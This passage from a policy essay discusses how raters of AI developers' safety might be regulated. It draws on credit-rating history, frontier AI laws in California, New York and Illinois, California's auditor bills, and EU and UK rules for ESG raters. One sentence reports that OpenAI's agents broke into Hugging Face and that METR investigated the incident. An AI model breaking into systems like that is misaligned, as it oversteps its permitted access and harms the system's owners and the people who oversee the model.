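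Other rules set a minimum grade. Regulation M, which bars sellers of new securities from manipulating the market, used to exempt many debt securities that a recognised agency had rated investment grade (BBB or better), as FindKnowDo's *SEC Eliminates Credit Rating References from Rules on Market Manipulation* explains.

These rules made a high grade valuable even if no one believed it. A bank could prefer a AAA security because it tied up less capital, so the issuer would pay for the grade and had less need of an agency that investors trusted. The rules also made downgrades more dangerous. When a security fell from AAA to BB, every bank that held it needed ten times as much capital against it, and many would want to sell at once. An agency that knew this might hesitate to downgrade when a warning was most needed.

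After the financial crisis, Congress reversed course on credit ratings. Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 told federal agencies to remove "any reference to or requirement of reliance on credit ratings" and find other standards. Mollengarden's *Credit Ratings, Congress, and Mandatory Self-Reliance* points out that this section took text out, while most of the act added rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the last of its six sets of changes in June 2023, thirteen years after the law passed, according to its *Statement on Removing References of Credit Ratings from Regulation M*.

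It took so long partly because substitutes were hard to find. De Pascalis (2016), in *Reducing regulatory reliance on credit ratings to address investors' over-reliance*, cites the lack of a valid, universally accepted alternative. For Regulation M, the SEC chose a standard based on credit risk models. Lizarraga (2023), then an SEC commissioner, said this standard would minimise evasion and manipulation. By contrast, the international Basel standards still use outside ratings to set banks' capital requirements, according to the law firm Chapman and Cutler.

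There is a respectable case for laws that rely on ratings, but it depends on raters agreeing closely and having a long record, which AI ratings lack. Credit ratings had both, and relying on them still did great damage once the agencies rated securities they understood poorly.

### What new laws give a rater to read

Regulators can more easily help raters than rely on their ratings. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and review them every year. Before releasing a new or modified frontier model, a developer must also publish a report that summarises the model's capabilities, as Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* explains. New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice give their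 frameworks and model reports to the European Commission's AI Office.

| Law or code | Documents | Incident reports | Outside checks | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Public | To the state within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if danger is imminent | No required audit | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Public | To the state within 72 hours | No required audit | Takes effect in January 2027 |
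| Illinois SB 315 | Public | To the state | Audit every year from January 2028 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | To the AI Office, with public summaries where necessary | To the AI Office | Outside evaluation of models, with exceptions | Voluntary, but the legal duties behind it are binding |

The main gap is verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticizes SB 53 for holding companies to their own commitments without a systematic way to verify that they keep them. Enforcement has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An earlier draft would have required independent audits from 2030, but its sponsors dropped the requirement to meet opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. New York's legislature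 also passed an audit requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiation heavily influenced by industry, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

Illinois kept its audit requirement, so developers there must hire an independent third party every year to check whether they comply with their own frameworks. The state can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The audits could greatly help SaferAI, which scores the promises companies make in their frameworks, because a high score for a strong promise means more if an auditor has confirmed that the company keeps it. But an audit can't make a weak promise stronger, and a company that promises little will find it easier to pass.

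Incident reports will be of limited use to raters. The summaries that California will publish from 2027 will be anonymised and aggregated, according to ObjectSecurity, a security company. If a summary gives a total of seven incidents, a rater won't know whether they all came from one company. The state will know, so it could test the ratings itself by comparing each rater's dated scores with the incidents on file and publishing only whether low-rated developers had more of them. Nobody outside government could run this test. The result would still be weak, because there are so few developers, and it would be subject to all the problems of reporting and exposure.

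Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53's approach as "trust but verify", in which companies design and disclose their own safety practices and the government checks their claims. The law is now much stronger on disclosure than on checking.

### Private verifiers

California is preparing a market for private verifiers, who, unlike raters, have access inside the company. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026. SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to publish criteria for "independent verification organizations" by January 2028. AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors by January 2029 and, from that date, bars unregistered auditors from auditing compliance with state law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

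Neither law requires a developer to hire anyone. Under SB 813, an audit done to an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm, whereas the first version provided immunity. SB 813 also requires the state to disclose prominently that it isn't endorsing any AI system. These changes avoid the worst of the credit-rating precedent, because a court can still find that a certified system was dangerous.

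Payment remains a weakness of SB 813, which lets a company pay its verifier market rates as long as the amount doesn't depend on the result. But the company still chooses its verifier, so a strict one may not get next year's contract. The bill doesn't include random assignment of verifiers or central payment, the remedies that worked in Gujarat.

Even well-intentioned evaluators can find it hard to be independent of developers. METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI to investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). METR also used a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. This doesn't discredit METR's findings, but few non-profits could pay for that much computing themselves.

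*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that even the best outside assessments of AI companies don't draw extensively on non-public information, as auditors in older industries routinely do. It proposes four levels of assurance, from an audit over a limited period to continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. These levels would help raters, who may now give a week's outside testing the same credit as a year's access.

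Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to require AI companies to give outside evaluators access. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines federal legislation that would require risk assessment, testing, auditing and evaluators embedded in each company, and would limit how fast AI can improve itself. Anthropic had already promised outside evaluators permanent access to its safety practices (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). In his earlier essay, Amodei explained why the company's own long reports weren't enough: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Developers also choose what to include in almost everything else that raters read.

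### Do such rules protect the leaders?

Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the November proposals were received coldly outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called them "regulatory capture", Axios reported. Karpf (2026) had already criticized Amodei's September essay in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objecting that Amodei's company was winning the race it wanted to slow and asking whether the industry should be allowed to police itself.

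Rules can entrench the leading companies through compliance costs. A $5 million audit is 1% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million and 0.01% for one that takes in $50 billion. The state laws limit this problem by applying their main duties only to large developers, which SB 53 defines as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This protects start-ups, but a company just above the threshold is still at a disadvantage.

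Competitors that copy the leading AI developers should worry more than they do about the choice of criteria. SB 813's working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts, and the engineers will naturally propose what their own companies already do. A standard modelled on the five leading developers would omit many of the best commitments, which other companies have made. It could also favour developers that keep their model weights private and penalise those that release them, for no good reason.

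Outside testing may still be a good idea. OpenAI supported both California bills, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). It may have been concerned about safety, wanted rules that rivals would find harder to meet, or both. A legislature can largely ignore the motive if it makes companies pay into a common fund, has a public body assign the verifiers, and prevents developers from forming a majority of those who write the criteria.

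### Rules for raters in other fields

ESG raters in the EU have had their own regulation, 2024/3005, since 2 July 2026. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) supervises them directly, as its *ESG Rating Providers* explains. Larger raters that were already operating had to notify ESMA by 2 August and apply for permission by 2 November, according to Linklaters' *ESMA issues statement on publication or distribution of ESG ratings*.

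The regulation lets raters choose their own methods but requires them to explain those methods to the public and, in more detail, to users and rated companies. They must also manage conflicts of interest and keep rating separate from their other business. A&O Shearman's *Delegated Regulations on transparency and integrity of ESG rating activities* (2026) reports that detailed standards on disclosure and separation came out on 28 July, and ESMA can charge fees and impose fines. After five months, there is no evidence on whether these rules make ratings more accurate.

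Small raters face lighter requirements, but those already operating had until 2 November to notify ESMA, and any that didn't must stop.

Britain is moving more slowly and will start regulating ESG ratings in June 2028, under the Financial Conduct Authority. The authority's proposed rules cover transparency, governance, conflicts of interest and complaints. Like the EU's rules, they would govern how raters behave but let them choose what to measure.

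The only rules for cyber security raters are voluntary principles that the US Chamber of Commerce published in 2017. Under these principles, raters should let companies dispute their scores, give notice before changing their methods, make sure that a company can't improve its score by becoming a customer, and provide evidence of how well past scores performed. The last principle would be the most valuable for AI ratings, but no rater of AI developers could meet it today.

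### Whether to regulate AI raters now

The best reason to regulate AI raters is that their readers can't see conflicts of interest. SaferAI chose to disclose its work for G42, but a less scrupulous rater could have kept quiet. The temptation to hide conflicts will grow if ratings start to affect large contracts. Someone will then sell developers ratings, or advice on how to improve them, and honest raters may lose business to lenient ones. Rules are easier to introduce before an industry depends on such fees.

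Opponents of California's verifier laws have made arguments that also apply to raters. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group, argued that AI auditing methods are still developing and that official designation could favour some of them too early. It added that designation gives an organisation credibility it may not have earned, and that voluntary audits could become expected in practice once courts take them into account. The group has an interest in the outcome because its members include companies that might face audits, though OpenAI, also a member, took the opposite position.

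The point about immature methods applies strongly to ratings, because officially approving one checklist would discourage the variety that lets researchers compare methods. Supporters of early rules reply that shared standards have to start somewhere. At a hearing on AB 1405, the head of the Transparency Coalition compared registered auditors to those who check companies' accounts, according to Citizen Portal. But nobody can yet tell whether a safety grade is correct the way accountants can with a balance sheet.

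The cost of complying with rules matters too, because most AI raters are non-profits that give their ratings away. If a group with a budget of $1 million had to spend $150,000 on compliance, it would have 15% less for rating. Legal liability could be worse. Chapman and Cutler explain that Dodd-Frank exposed credit raters to lawsuits over ratings quoted in the registration documents for asset-backed securities, and that issuers needed a rater's consent to include its ratings. The big agencies refused, and the SEC had to let issuers leave the ratings out. A small non-profit facing lawyers from a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars would probably give in sooner than those agencies did.

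California's new laws don't seem to apply to today's raters. The laws cover audits of compliance with state law done "on behalf of a third party", whereas the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI publish ratings on their own initiative. If an insurer hired a rater to check a developer's compliance, the rater might well have to register.

For now, it makes sense for the rules to depend on how a rater makes money and whether its ratings have legal effect. A rater that publishes free opinions could reasonably be required to disclose its funders and any work for the companies it rates, and to keep dated copies of its methods and scores. This would cost little and make the ratings easier to test. Raters that sell ratings or advice to developers should also have to keep the two businesses separate, as ESG raters in the EU do. If a legislature wants to use grades to decide who may release a model,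 it should first ask the rater for a record of how its past scores performed, which security raters are expected to provide under the Chamber's principles.
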